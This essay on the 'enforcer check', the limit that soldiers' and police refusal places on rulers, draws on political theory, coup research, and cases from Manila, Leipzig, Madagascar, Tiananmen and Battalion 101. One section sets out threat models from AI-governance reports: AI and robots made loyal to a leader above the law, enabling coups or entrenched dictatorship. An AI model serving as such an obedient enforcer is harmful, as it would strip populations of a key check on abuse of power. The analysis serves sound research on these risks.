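# Automated armies and police and the end of reliance on human enforcers

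## Why rulers have needed people to enforce their orders

Enforcers are the people who carry out a government's coercive orders: soldiers, police officers, prison guards, and the officials who sign warrants or seize property. Rulers have always depended on them, because a president or a king can order an arrest, a curfew or a massacre but needs other people to carry it out. Those people sometimes refuse, and the limit this places on a ruler's power is the enforcer check. It doesn't depend on law, as courts and elections do, and it can restrain dictators as well as elected governments. Armed drones, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) have raised the question of whether a ruler could use machines instead and escape the check.

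A ruler alone could not control even one street, and so depends on enforcers, who are themselves heavily outnumbered. In a country of fifty million people with half a million soldiers and police, there is one enforcer for every ninety-nine other people, too few to hold them down if they all resisted at once. Rulers can still command the population because enforcers obey and everyone else expects them to.

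### From La Boétie to Arendt

In the early 1550s, while still a student, the French jurist Étienne de La Boétie argued in *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant depends on his subjects to enforce his rule. The tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, La Boétie wrote, so he borrows from his subjects the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. If they stopped serving him, he would fall like a colossus without its pedestal. La Boétie described a hierarchy in which five or six accomplices have the tyrant's ear, six hundred people profit under them, six thousand hold offices under the six hundred, and millions more are tied to the tyrant through these ranks. He thought little of bodyguards, and remarked that more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than saved by them.

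The two passages are in tension. A tyrant would be helpless if nobody served him, but thousands of people gain by serving him, and they can punish anyone who stops alone. La Boétie's remedy therefore works only if many people stop at about the same time, which is much harder than resolving to be free.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume narrowed the claim two centuries later. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, against their will, but he had to lead his mamluks (slave soldiers) or praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion". On this view, a ruler can govern without the population's consent but needs the consent of his guards. That consent could rest on a belief that the government serves their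 interests, or on a belief that the ruler has a right to govern. Hume put fear second to both, because a tyrant has little physical power alone, and people who fear him fear what others will do on his behalf.

In *On Violence*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguished power from violence, terms that most political writers had used interchangeably. Power, for Arendt, is the ability of people to act together, and it lasts only as long as the group does. Violence relies on implements, so a few people can use it against many, but somebody still has to wield them. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, but she argued that this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. Once they are unwilling, the weapons change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian revolution. Even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers.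 Arendt also noticed that a regime can survive long after it has lost support because nobody tests it. Years without open refusal are therefore weak evidence that the enforcers are loyal.

She allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". She thought only this development could overturn the advantage of power over violence. The idea came from M. W. Thring, who forecast in a 1968 book on future weapons that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), an earlier version of the same essay, had already cited this forecast. Thring was badly wrong about the date, but Arendt's reasoning does not depend on it, and later writers have mostly reconstructed her argument without the timetable.

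### Whose support a ruler needs

Selectorate theory, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, gives a more exact answer than "the enforcers" to the question of whom a ruler has to keep content. It describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, which is roughly the voters in a democracy or the royal family in Saudi Arabia. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

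Leaders keep that support by spending on public goods, such as clean water or national defence, which benefit everybody, or on private goods, such as cash and contracts, which go only to supporters. Rivals are always ready to make a better offer. In *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a recorded Harvard Growth Lab talk on the theory, one speaker says that a leader has to pay the coalition just enough that its members would not gain by defecting to a rival.

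The size of a ruler's coalition determines whether private payments or public services are the cheaper way to keep its support. If a ruler has $100 million to give away, each member of a coalition of 1,000 would get $100,000, enough to make loyalty worthwhile. Ten million voters would get only $10 each, so the ruler would do better to build hospitals. A ruler with a small coalition can therefore neglect nearly everyone else.

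A large selectorate also makes the ruler less dependent on his own supporters. Someone who helps a rival into office may not get a place in the rival's coalition. If the rival picked members at random, the chance of a place would be W/S, or one in a hundred with 1,000 places and a selectorate of 100,000. At those odds, supporters will stay loyal for modest rewards. *Policy Failure and Political Survival*, a paper on the theory, describes the result as a norm of loyalty that lets leaders stay in power with less effort.

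In harsh autocracies, the enforcers may be most of the winning coalition. King Leopold II ruled the Congo in the late nineteenth century with little more than a small circle of associates and the Force Publique, his colonial army. Selectorate theory explains well why such a force expects good pay. It explains less well why a soldier might accept the pay and still refuse to shoot, because it assumes that supporters choose between leaders by comparing the rewards each offers.

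Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent action, offered a looser account that allows for both motives. He argued that a ruler depends on "pillars of support", the groups and institutions whose cooperation keeps the government going, including the army, police, civil servants and business owners. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, interviewed for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Mightier Than the Sword*, traces the idea back to Arendt and Henry David Thoreau, and describes an uprising as a contest in which each side tries to divide the other. Which pillar the opposition tries to win over depends on whom it knows. A broad movement may have relatives and neighbours among conscript soldiers. A movement with no such ties may find it pointless or dangerous to approach the army, and will often turn to business elites instead. If machines replaced soldiers and police, the opposition could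 no longer win over that pillar, but the machines would not by themselves replace the people who pay taxes, run ministries or keep the ports open.

### Refusal, defection, loyalty shift and coup

Enforcers can fail a ruler in several ways, and the differences affect who governs afterwards.

Refusal is any deliberate failure to carry out an order, from open disobedience to stalling or aiming high. In October 2000, police in Belgrade received an order to fire live rounds at a crowd protesting against Slobodan Milošević's fraudulent claim to have won an election. Chenoweth recounts in the Harvard Kennedy School interview that officers who refused by holding their fire later gave reasons such as thinking they saw a neighbour in the crowd.

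Defection is refusal by a whole unit or force, which may stop defending the ruler, back the opposition or take power itself. Police can defect without joining a protest. The Belgrade police defected when they stepped aside as a body and demonstrators walked through their line into the parliament.

A loyalty shift is a defection that stops short of seizing power. Egypt's army made one in 2011, when it refused President Hosni Mubarak's order to put down an uprising. In a coup, people inside the state, usually soldiers, remove the ruler and take over. The same army did that in 2013, when it ousted the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. Soldiers who refuse to attack a crowd may be protecting their own position, and the same motive may later lead them to stage a coup.

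### The argument that machines would end the check

Over the past decade several writers have revived Arendt's exception and filled in its steps. Their versions differ, but the argument they share has seven premises:

1. Rulers depend on enforcers to impose their will.
2. Enforcers sometimes refuse.
3. Refusal matters: it brings some rulers down, and the fear of it restrains others.
4. Machines can replace enforcers.
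5. Running the machines would take few people.
6. Rulers will soon be able to afford the machines.
7. The machines will obey.

If all seven claims hold, a ruler could use force against a whole population and nobody in the chain of command could stop it. Historical records provide direct evidence on the claims about human refusal. The claims about machines rest partly on evidence from present systems and partly on forecasts.

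The researcher Heather Roff made an early version of this argument in a 2016 essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Debate about autonomous weapons had focused on war between states, but Roff asked what an authoritarian government would do with them at home. The essay starts from selectorate theory, in which a leader ordinarily has to reward the winning coalition. A leader with cheap and reliable automated force could instead frighten the coalition's members into obedience. Weapons linked to facial recognition and to records of people's movements and online activity could find their own targets, and the leader would not face demands for higher pay, as can happen with human enforcers.

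Roff considered the objection that leaders need large bureaucracies, whose members want something in return. Roff replied that no system of oppression has yet operated without human beings to do the terrorising. Roff granted that people might still rise up eventually, and thought the outcome would depend on the type of regime, its technology, and its access to foreign aid or natural wealth.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they need human labour and cooperation to run. In their account, human security forces tie a government to its population in two ways. The government cannot antagonise its forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because the forces could then overthrow it or stand by while others did. The forces can also refuse particular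 orders, collectively or individually. Automation weakens both ties. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a state predict unrest and stop it early, in which case the confrontation where police must choose whether to obey might never happen.

Human enforcers can obstruct people trying to seize power as well as rulers trying to keep it. Anyone who stages a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that established democracies seldom see even an attempt because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The report considers AI that is far more capable than the systems of early 2025 and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. It warns that leaders could make such AI loyal to themselves above the law. They would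 not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

These accounts disagree about who would end up in charge. Roff had in mind a dictator who stays in power, and Forethought a small group or a single person who takes over, possibly in a democracy. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, nobody has to plot to take power. Governments automate because rival states do and because it saves money, and the leaders may eventually lose control too. The first two accounts depend on obedient machines, since a dictator or coup leader needs them to win. In the third, the population could lose its hold over the state even if the machines obeyed nobody, so long as the state no longer relied on people to use force.

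*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that a dictator's human supporters can become dissatisfied and abandon him, and no regime can be sure that their loyalty will last. It argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI, for instance by repeatedly replacing an AI workforce with fresh copies of one loyal model.

Most of the premises can be partly true. A person steers a remote-controlled machine, a supervised machine acts by itself while a person can intervene, and an autonomous machine selects its targets and applies force without further human input. Each step toward autonomy may reduce the minimum enforcing group, which is the smallest number of people whose cooperation is needed to impose a ruler's will by force. A ruler could gain a great deal before that number reached zero.

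A reader commenting under the Duck of Minerva essay considered a case in which riot-control robots still need many human supervisors. There could be fewer supervisors than there are riot police now. They would face no physical risk, digital records would show what each of them did, and they could sit unarmed in a handful of buildings, watched by a few armed loyalists.

The people a ruler still needed might also find it easier to obey. Writing about Arendt and drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz conceded that no tyrant could act entirely alone, because somebody must build, program and maintain the machines. But he thought a programmer or an electrician could justify that work far more easily than a secret policeman can justify arresting and killing dissenters.

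## When armies and police abandon a ruler

When a few soldiers here and there refuse orders, a ruler can usually survive by punishing them and sending others. Defection by whole units is more dangerous because it can spread through an army in a day or two, even after years of apparent loyalty.

This speed is easier to understand if each officer mainly wants to end up on the winning side. Officers who defect can expect prison or worse if the ruler survives, while those who stay loyal may face a purge or a trial under the next government if the ruler falls. Suppose the first outcome is three times as bad for an officer as the second, and let p be the chance that the ruler falls. The expected harm is then 3(1 − p) from defecting and p from staying loyal, so the officer should defect only if p is above three quarters. But p depends mostly on what other officers, who are making the same calculation,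 decide to do.

### How one threshold can decide the outcome

The American sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple model of such situations in 1978, using riots as an example. Applied to an army of ten units, the model gives each unit a threshold, the number of other units that must defect before it does.

| Unit | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
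| Threshold, stable army | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold, collapsing army | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In the stable army, unit A defects by itself. Every other unit is waiting for at least two defections, so nobody follows, and the ruler can punish A and stay in power. In the collapsing army, B needs only one defection, so it follows A. Those two defections bring in C, the third brings in D, and so on until all ten units have defected. The average threshold is 4.6 in the stable army and 4.5 in the collapsing one. An informer reporting accurately on the officers' general mood would have noticed almost no difference between them.

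A false report can have the same effect as a real change of mind. If the officers of the stable army wrongly believe that two units have defected, B and C will defect. Three units will then have defected, which is enough for D to join them, and the rest will follow.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". In his account, plotters succeed by persuading other officers that almost the whole military is already with them. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, contrasts his view with two more familiar ones, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular side.

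Singh calls this "making a fact". It explains why plotters so often head for the main radio or television station, since a broadcast reaches all the officers at once and each knows that the others have heard it. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh also thinks plotters should spend little of the broadcast on their grievances and announce that they have already won.

Singh found a strong correlation between success and the ability to project control. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because plotters strong enough to take a broadcasting station may also be strong enough to win a fight. He also found that senior generals succeed more often than junior officers. This fits his theory, since generals have more influence over their colleagues, but they command more troops too. Capozza's *When Coups Win*, a working paper that also models coups as coordination within an elite,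 reports that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a coup as a battle. Capozza cautions against reading much into success rates, which are near one half, because plotters choose when to strike and so the rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept.

### What generals stand to gain or lose

The threshold model does not explain why some officers have lower thresholds than others. Most other explanations of defection address this difference, so they compete with each other more than with the model.

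Aurel Croissant, David Kuehn and Tanja Eschenauer-Engler emphasise the interests of generals. They identified forty episodes between 1946 and 2014 in which a largely nonviolent mass movement threatened a dictator and his survival depended on the military. The military cracked down in 19 episodes, shifted its loyalty in 15 and staged a coup in six, according to Croissant's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator's Endgame* on the BTI Blog. In the group's game-theoretic model, military leaders pick whichever of these options leaves them best off, and the dictator offers them money and political privileges to try to make repression the most profitable. Croissant expects the outcome to depend mainly on how the dictator controls the army, how broad the protest movement is, how divided the military is, and whether its leaders have already taken part in human rights abuses.

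*The Dictator's Endgame*, a project page at the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA), reports that crackdowns in the project's data were more likely under military regimes and under civilian dictators who had filled the high command with loyalists chosen along ethnic lines. Armies with no record of gross abuses had less to fear from a change of regime and were more willing to let the dictator fall.

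Fear of prosecution can lead a general to abandon a ruler or stay loyal. A general who has not yet ordered any killings can protect himself by refusing the first such order. If he has already ordered killings, defecting may achieve little, because the next government could put him on trial anyway. A believable promise of amnesty might do more to win him over than a larger crowd of protesters.

Croissant called these explanations preliminary. Forty episodes is a small sample for testing four conditions that may act together. The model also covers only bargaining between the dictator and the military leadership, so it cannot distinguish generals who wanted the ruler gone from generals who would have defended him but doubted that their troops would shoot.

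### Recruits, crowds and time

Conscripts seem less likely than career soldiers to shoot at protesters, because they serve briefly and come from the same neighbourhoods as the protesters. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, studied whether protesters expect this. During Algeria's 2019 uprising, they ran an online survey experiment that reminded some respondents that the army consisted largely of conscripts. Those respondents expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. They thought officers might want to defend the regime but conscripts would resist orders to do so. Cebul and Grewal then compared countries from 1945 to 2013 and found that conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given year.

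These results are mostly about the beliefs of protesters. Conscription was also associated with more defections in the cross-country data, but countries that draft their citizens may differ from others in ways that the controls miss. *Algeria's Uprising* (Grewal, Kilavuz and Kubinec, 2019) provides more direct evidence on soldiers, from an online survey of over 9,000 Algerians, including 1,700 military personnel. According to a summary on civilresistance.info, soldiers and junior officers strongly supported the protests, while senior officers were much more critical of democracy and popular revolution. Soldiers' survey answers may not match what they would do under orders.

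A conscript army does not always side with protesters. In Iran, nearly all young men are liable for service, but wealthier families often bribe their sons' way out, and many conscripts serve in noncombat roles. According to Good Authority's *Why Iran's conscript army didn't side with protesters*, such exemptions and exclusions can produce a conscript army whose soldiers identify more with the regime.

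Whether a crowd is violent also affects how soldiers defect. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) separates several kinds of disloyalty that earlier studies had combined. Nonviolent campaigns made large loyalty shifts more likely, along with shirking, open criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support. Violent campaigns made desertion and switching sides more likely. Dahl and colleagues explain the difference by what soldiers stand to lose by repressing, fighting or leaving. Soldiers facing an unarmed crowd can simply do nothing, but doing nothing is seldom safe when they are under fire.

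Larger crowds also bring more defections. Mark Williamson's *A long walk to freedom?* (2018) cites Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's finding that the largest nonviolent campaigns have a more than 50 per cent higher probability of causing defections than the smallest. Some of this may be reverse causation, since people are more willing to join a protest once they hear soldiers won't shoot.

Williamson studied how the chance of defection changes over the course of a campaign. Using data on 250 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1945 and 2006, he found that 47 per cent of the nonviolent ones caused defections. Among the longer campaigns that caused none in their first year, only 22 per cent caused any later. After controls for repression, foreign support, population and income, each additional year lowered the probability of defection by about 3.2 percentage points.

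Williamson argues that soldiers learn from watching each other. Early in an uprising, nobody knows which units will obey. Each time a unit obeys, the others become more confident that it will obey again and that the ruler will survive. Protesters also get discouraged and stay home, which makes the movement look weaker to the soldiers.

The figures also fit a simpler explanation. Armies that were always likely to defect tend to do so early, which leaves the longest campaigns facing the most loyal armies, even if no soldier changes his mind. Defections can also set off further defections. When Williamson left out the years after the first wave, the results were similar but slightly less robust.

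### The Philippines, February 1986

President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory over Corazon Aquino in a fraudulent election. A group of reformist officers allied with the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, planned to storm the presidential palace, but Marcos's chief of staff discovered the plot. On 22 February, expecting arrest, Enrile withdrew with the officers to a military camp in Manila and persuaded Fidel Ramos, the deputy chief of staff, to join the revolt. Enrile had little left to lose by defecting, which can lower a person's threshold to zero, so that they defect without waiting for others.

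The rebels had only a few hundred soldiers. Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, appealed over the radio for people to protect them, and huge crowds filled the avenue outside. On 23 February, the marines Marcos sent against the rebels, led by General Artemio Tadiar, turned their armoured vehicles back rather than drive through the crowd. The next morning Colonel Antonio Sotelo, under orders to move against the rebels, landed his helicopters in their camp and joined them. Colonel Braulio Balbas had artillery within range, but when a superior ordered him to fire, he stalled by saying he was still looking for maps. Rebel soldiers also took the government television station and cut Marcos off during a live appearance. Most of the armed forces soon changed sides, and Marcos fled on 25 February.

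### Leipzig, October 1989

On 9 October, the East German authorities assembled several thousand police, soldiers and party militiamen in Leipzig to stop a weekly demonstration. Some of the militiamen stayed away, but no unit changed sides. About 70,000 people came to the demonstration, far more than the authorities had expected. The conductor Kurt Masur and five other local figures, three of them Communist Party officials, appealed for calm in a statement broadcast over the city's loudspeakers.

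Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the district, called Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, for a decision, and Krenz promised to call back. With the crowd approaching and no answer from Berlin, Hackenberg and the district police chief told their forces to pull back and act only in self-defence. Krenz called with his approval after the danger had passed. Nine days later the party leader, Erich Honecker, resigned under pressure from his colleagues.

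Croissant and colleagues, whose case studies included East Germany, argued that dictators fell because they failed to credibly promise military leaders rewards and threaten them with punishment. That explanation fits the high command better than it fits Hackenberg, who had to choose between a massacre he might be blamed for and a retreat nobody had authorised. The size of the crowd, its restraint and doubts about the militia all favoured retreat, and we cannot tell from the outcome which mattered most.

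### Madagascar, October 2025

Protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar on 25 September 2025 and turned against President Andry Rajoelina. The gendarmerie, a militarised police force, responded violently, and the United Nations counted at least 22 deaths. In *Un an de Refondation*, Paingotra (2026) judges that this repression had halted the movement before part of the army intervened.

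That part was CAPSAT, the army's corps for personnel, administration and technical services. allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026), an anniversary report from the newspaper L'Express, describes how CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michaël Randrianirina, released a video on the morning of 11 October. He urged soldiers, gendarmes and police to refuse to be paid for shooting at their friends, brothers and sisters. That afternoon he and his men drove out of their barracks in two armoured vehicles and opened a central square that gendarmes had blocked.

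The next day, CAPSAT officers announced that all orders to the armed forces would now come from their headquarters (Connor 2025, *Madagascar*). Within hours, the general they had chosen became chief of the army staff with the approval of the armed forces minister, whom Rajoelina had appointed only a week earlier. The officers had claimed control of the whole military before they had it, which is close to what Singh means by making a fact. Rajoelina left the country the same day. On 14 October, three days after the officers shifted their loyalty, parliament impeached him and Randrianirina announced that the army had taken power.

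Other officers had reasons to take the claim seriously. According to DW's *Madagascar* (2025), CAPSAT was not a front-line combat unit, but it controlled the army's personnel management and logistics and had backed the revolt that first brought Rajoelina to power in 2009. Rajoelina had placed loyalists in other units but had little influence over this one.

CAPSAT's motives are disputed. An analyst interviewed by DW said its leaders had close links to business elites who had grown suspicious of Rajoelina. Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that military figures used the protests to make a coup look legitimate. CAPSAT could have acted out of both sympathy for the protesters and ambition. In October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026), Randrianirina said that some of his close collaborators were plotting to overthrow him.

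### Generals and the ranks

*The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (Eschenauer-Engler, 2023) criticises most research on coups and uprisings for treating the military as a single actor. It compares two coups from 1969. Muammar al-Gaddafi and other low-ranking officers abolished the monarchy in Libya, while the three service chiefs in Brazil removed an ailing president but kept the military regime.

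Rank also affects what a defector can achieve. Ramos could bring other commanders with him, and Hackenberg and the police chief could withdraw an entire force with one order. Ordinary soldiers can rarely do this, but they can make it risky to order them to shoot, because if they disobey in public, other units learn that the command is weak. A general who doubts his men may therefore keep them in barracks, or change sides himself, to hold the army together. This looks from outside like the general's decision alone, so records of defections probably understate ordinary soldiers' influence.

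### If the units were machines

Machines under a single command would have no thresholds of their own. A rebel broadcast could not persuade them that the ruler was finished, and one unit's defection would not encourage the next. The people who controlled them would still want to be on the winning side. But if one commander controlled all ten units in the earlier example, he alone would decide whether they defected, and he would see no smaller defections beforehand that might change his mind.

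As long as the ruler needed generals to operate the machines, they could still bargain for money and would still fear prosecution. Ties to the protesters would influence only the remaining staff, and protesters would know this. If reminding Algerians about conscripts made them more willing to march, seeing robots might make people less willing, although Cebul and Grewal did not test that.

A peaceful crowd gives soldiers little reason to fear for their lives. That would make no difference to a machine, and a remote operator would be safe even from a violent crowd. A large crowd could still block streets or overwhelm the machines, but its size would no longer convince the units facing it that the ruler was about to fall. The movement might also lose its best opportunity, the early weeks when soldiers do not yet know whether their comrades will obey.

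If machines had replaced Madagascar's gendarmes, many of the people Randrianirina asked not to shoot would not have been there. CAPSAT would still have been needed, because its influence came from administration and logistics, which an automated force also requires.

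## When individuals refuse to fire on civilians

Before a whole unit defects, somebody in it usually has to refuse alone, without knowing whether anyone will follow. Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite Chinese force based about 90 miles from Beijing. In May 1989, he refused to lead it into the capital against the protesters occupying Tiananmen Square. Historians knew of his decision mainly from interviews and rumours until November 2025, when a six-hour video of his secret court-martial appeared online.

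### General Xu's refusal

Xu was in a Beijing hospital with a kidney stone when his superiors summoned him on 18 May. They ordered him to bring in 15,000 armed men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles by 20 May. According to the trial transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he answered that the protests were a mass political movement and needed a political solution. He said that if force was unavoidable, the police could handle it, or the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He also asked how soldiers could carry out the order when good and bad people were mixed in the crowd. He told his superiors that they had the power to appoint him and could also dismiss him.

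Under pressure, he telephoned the order to the 38th's political commissar and added that he would not command the operation himself. He did not try to stop the army. He told the court that the unit should carry out the order but "as an individual, I was unwilling to participate". His lawyer called this passive non-execution, as distinct from obstructing the troops or inciting a rebellion.

Even this refusal lasted only a day. Torigian (2026) reports in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that fellow officers persuaded Xu on 19 May to lead the army after all, and that he began giving instructions for the deployment. He did not know that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, had decided the night before to strip him of his command. In the indictment, which appears in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), prosecutors left out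 this change of heart and claimed that he never told the regional leaders he would obey.

The 38th set off without Xu. Crowds kept it out of the city centre on 20 May, but on the night of 3 June, under a new commander, it shot its way into Beijing, hitting bystanders as well as people who resisted. The crackdown killed hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates, as The New York Times (2025) reports in *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. Xu received a five-year prison sentence, and in 2011 he told a Hong Kong newspaper that he had no regrets.

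His refusal frightened the leadership. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) describes rumours among the troops that the 38th's officers had resigned en masse. One soldier in another army took extra ammunition because he thought he might have to fight the 38th. But party elders responded by mobilising between 180,000 and 250,000 troops from across the country, so that the operation would not depend on any one commander.

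### How obedience changes with distance

Few other officers openly defied their orders in 1989, and the best-known experiments on obedience suggest that this is normal. In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

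Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and obedience varied widely between them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. Of the 740 volunteers in those versions, 323 (43.6 per cent) went that far. The table gives some of the paper's figures.

| What Milgram changed | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
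|---|---|
| Learner in another room and silent | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in another room but audible (baseline) | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the volunteer reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can only be telephoned | 9 of 40 |
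| Two other "teachers" refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Volunteer chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

Obedience fell by about half between the baseline and the version in which the volunteer had to touch the learner, but hearing him scream from the next room made almost no difference. This suggests that volunteers were affected by the learner's physical presence, not just by knowing he was in pain.

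The experimenter's presence had the opposite effect, and far fewer people obeyed once he had left. Milgram never varied both distances in one experiment, but Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb did, in a milder version that stopped at 150 volts. They randomly assigned 160 people to four room arrangements. When the learner was in the same room as the participant, 57 of 80 people obeyed every instruction, compared with 70 of 80 when he was elsewhere. When the experimenter was in the room, 69 of 80 obeyed, compared with 59 of 80 when he was not. Obedience was highest when the experimenter was close and the learner was behind a wall, according to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024).

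Researchers still dispute what Milgram measured. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews that his volunteers gave straight after the experiment, and most of the volunteers doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed, according to the magazine The Psychologist. But in a reanalysis of Milgram's own data, reported in Scientific American, volunteers overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real. If many doubted the shocks, bringing the learner closer may have reduced obedience partly by making his pain harder to disbelieve. The volunteers were also free to walk out, whereas a soldier who refuses may go to prison, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many soldiers would obey. The effect of distance is more likely to apply to soldiers, since it appeared both in Milgram's own experiments and in a randomised experiment about sixty years later.

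### Reserve Police Battalion 101

In July 1942, the German Reserve Police Battalion 101 received orders to round up the 1,800 Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, send the young men to a labour camp, and shoot everyone else. The battalion consisted of about 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, reconstructed the day from judicial records, including interrogations of 210 former members of the battalion.

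The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes as he explained the task. He then offered to excuse any older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, followed by ten or twelve more, and Trapp let them hand in their rifles. Later, a captain refused several men who asked for different work, but a sergeant gave others guard duty. Some lingered around the trucks and tried to look busy, and some deliberately shot past their victims. Several killed once or a few times and then asked to stop. By dusk the battalion had murdered about 1,500 people.

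In an excerpt from *Ordinary Men*, Browning (2024) estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers. Fear of execution doesn't explain why so few refused. In hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to the terrible punishment they all said was inevitable. Trapp resembles Xu in one respect. He hated the order and stayed away from the shooting, but he passed the order on, and other men carried it out.

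The battalion's later work was easier on the policemen. They drove Jews out of ghettos and onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, where others killed them out of the policemen's sight. Browning found that the policemen felt little responsibility for these deaths, which fits Milgram's result that 37 of 40 people took part when someone else gave the shocks.

Historians disagree about why the men killed. Browning emphasises conformity and their situation. Daniel Goldhagen, whose argument appears in The Wilson Quarterly's *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?*, thinks they believed that exterminating Jews was just. If Goldhagen is right, the battalion is weaker evidence of how police would treat a crowd they did not already hate.

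### Reluctance to kill face to face

The most famous evidence that soldiers are reluctant to kill is unreliable. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than about a quarter of US infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a typical battle. He said the figure came from group interviews after combat. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of such statistics, and that an officer who had accompanied him to interviews could not recall him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later studied wartime questionnaires completed by Canadian infantry officers and found little sign of a general failure to shoot. Even if Marshall was right, soldiers may have held their fire for reasons other than conscience, such as being pinned down by an enemy they couldn't see.

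The sociologist Randall Collins made a better case in *Violence* (2008), using photographs, video recordings and witnesses' accounts of many kinds of fights. Collins found that most confrontations end in bluster and that people who do fight are usually bad at it. He attributed this to the tension and fear that build up in direct confrontations. Violence happens when attackers find a way around the tension, for instance by acting as a group, picking a weak victim or striking from a distance. Recordings over-represent fights in public places. Collins also drew partly on Marshall, but his argument does not depend on Marshall's percentages.

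Tension can also make soldiers more dangerous. Collins used the term "forward panic" for cases where the tension suddenly breaks and attackers turn on people who can no longer resist. Something similar may have happened in Beijing. Wang Yongli, who was riding with the 38th, told Jacobs and Buckley that civilians threw bricks and attacked vehicles with iron bars. He said the soldiers, shaking with fear and rage, fired into the air and then into the crowd, although nobody had told them to shoot. Reluctance to kill at close range is therefore different from a moral objection to killing, and it can disappear quickly.

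### Quiet refusal

Most people who don't want to carry out an order have safer options than saying so to a superior. They can aim high, report sick, move slowly, pretend to misunderstand their instructions or leak the plan. Many of the soldiers sent to South Korea's parliament in 2024 deliberately moved slowly.

Xu Feng, who commanded the 116th Division in 1989, reportedly did more to keep troops out of the massacre by deceiving headquarters than Xu Qinxian did by objecting. Li Xiaoming, one of Xu Feng's soldiers, told Jacobs and Buckley that after Xu Feng learned of the bloodshed, he kept his men in the eastern suburbs, where there was less trouble, and pretended that a radio had broken while headquarters called repeatedly to ask where the division was. The story rests on one former soldier's memory. If it is accurate, Xu Feng's superiors had no refusal to punish and no reason to replace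 him that night.

Quiet refusal is hard to punish because it looks like incompetence, illness or bad luck, and a prosecutor has to prove intent. A commander may also prefer to accept the excuse, since other soldiers would learn from a trial that disobedience is possible. Sometimes even the person involved may not be able to tell illness from refusal. A captain in Battalion 101 had stomach cramps that Browning believes were at least partly caused by the killings, but he hid them to keep his command. Xu Qinxian had a genuine medical excuse but left his hospital bed to refuse in person.

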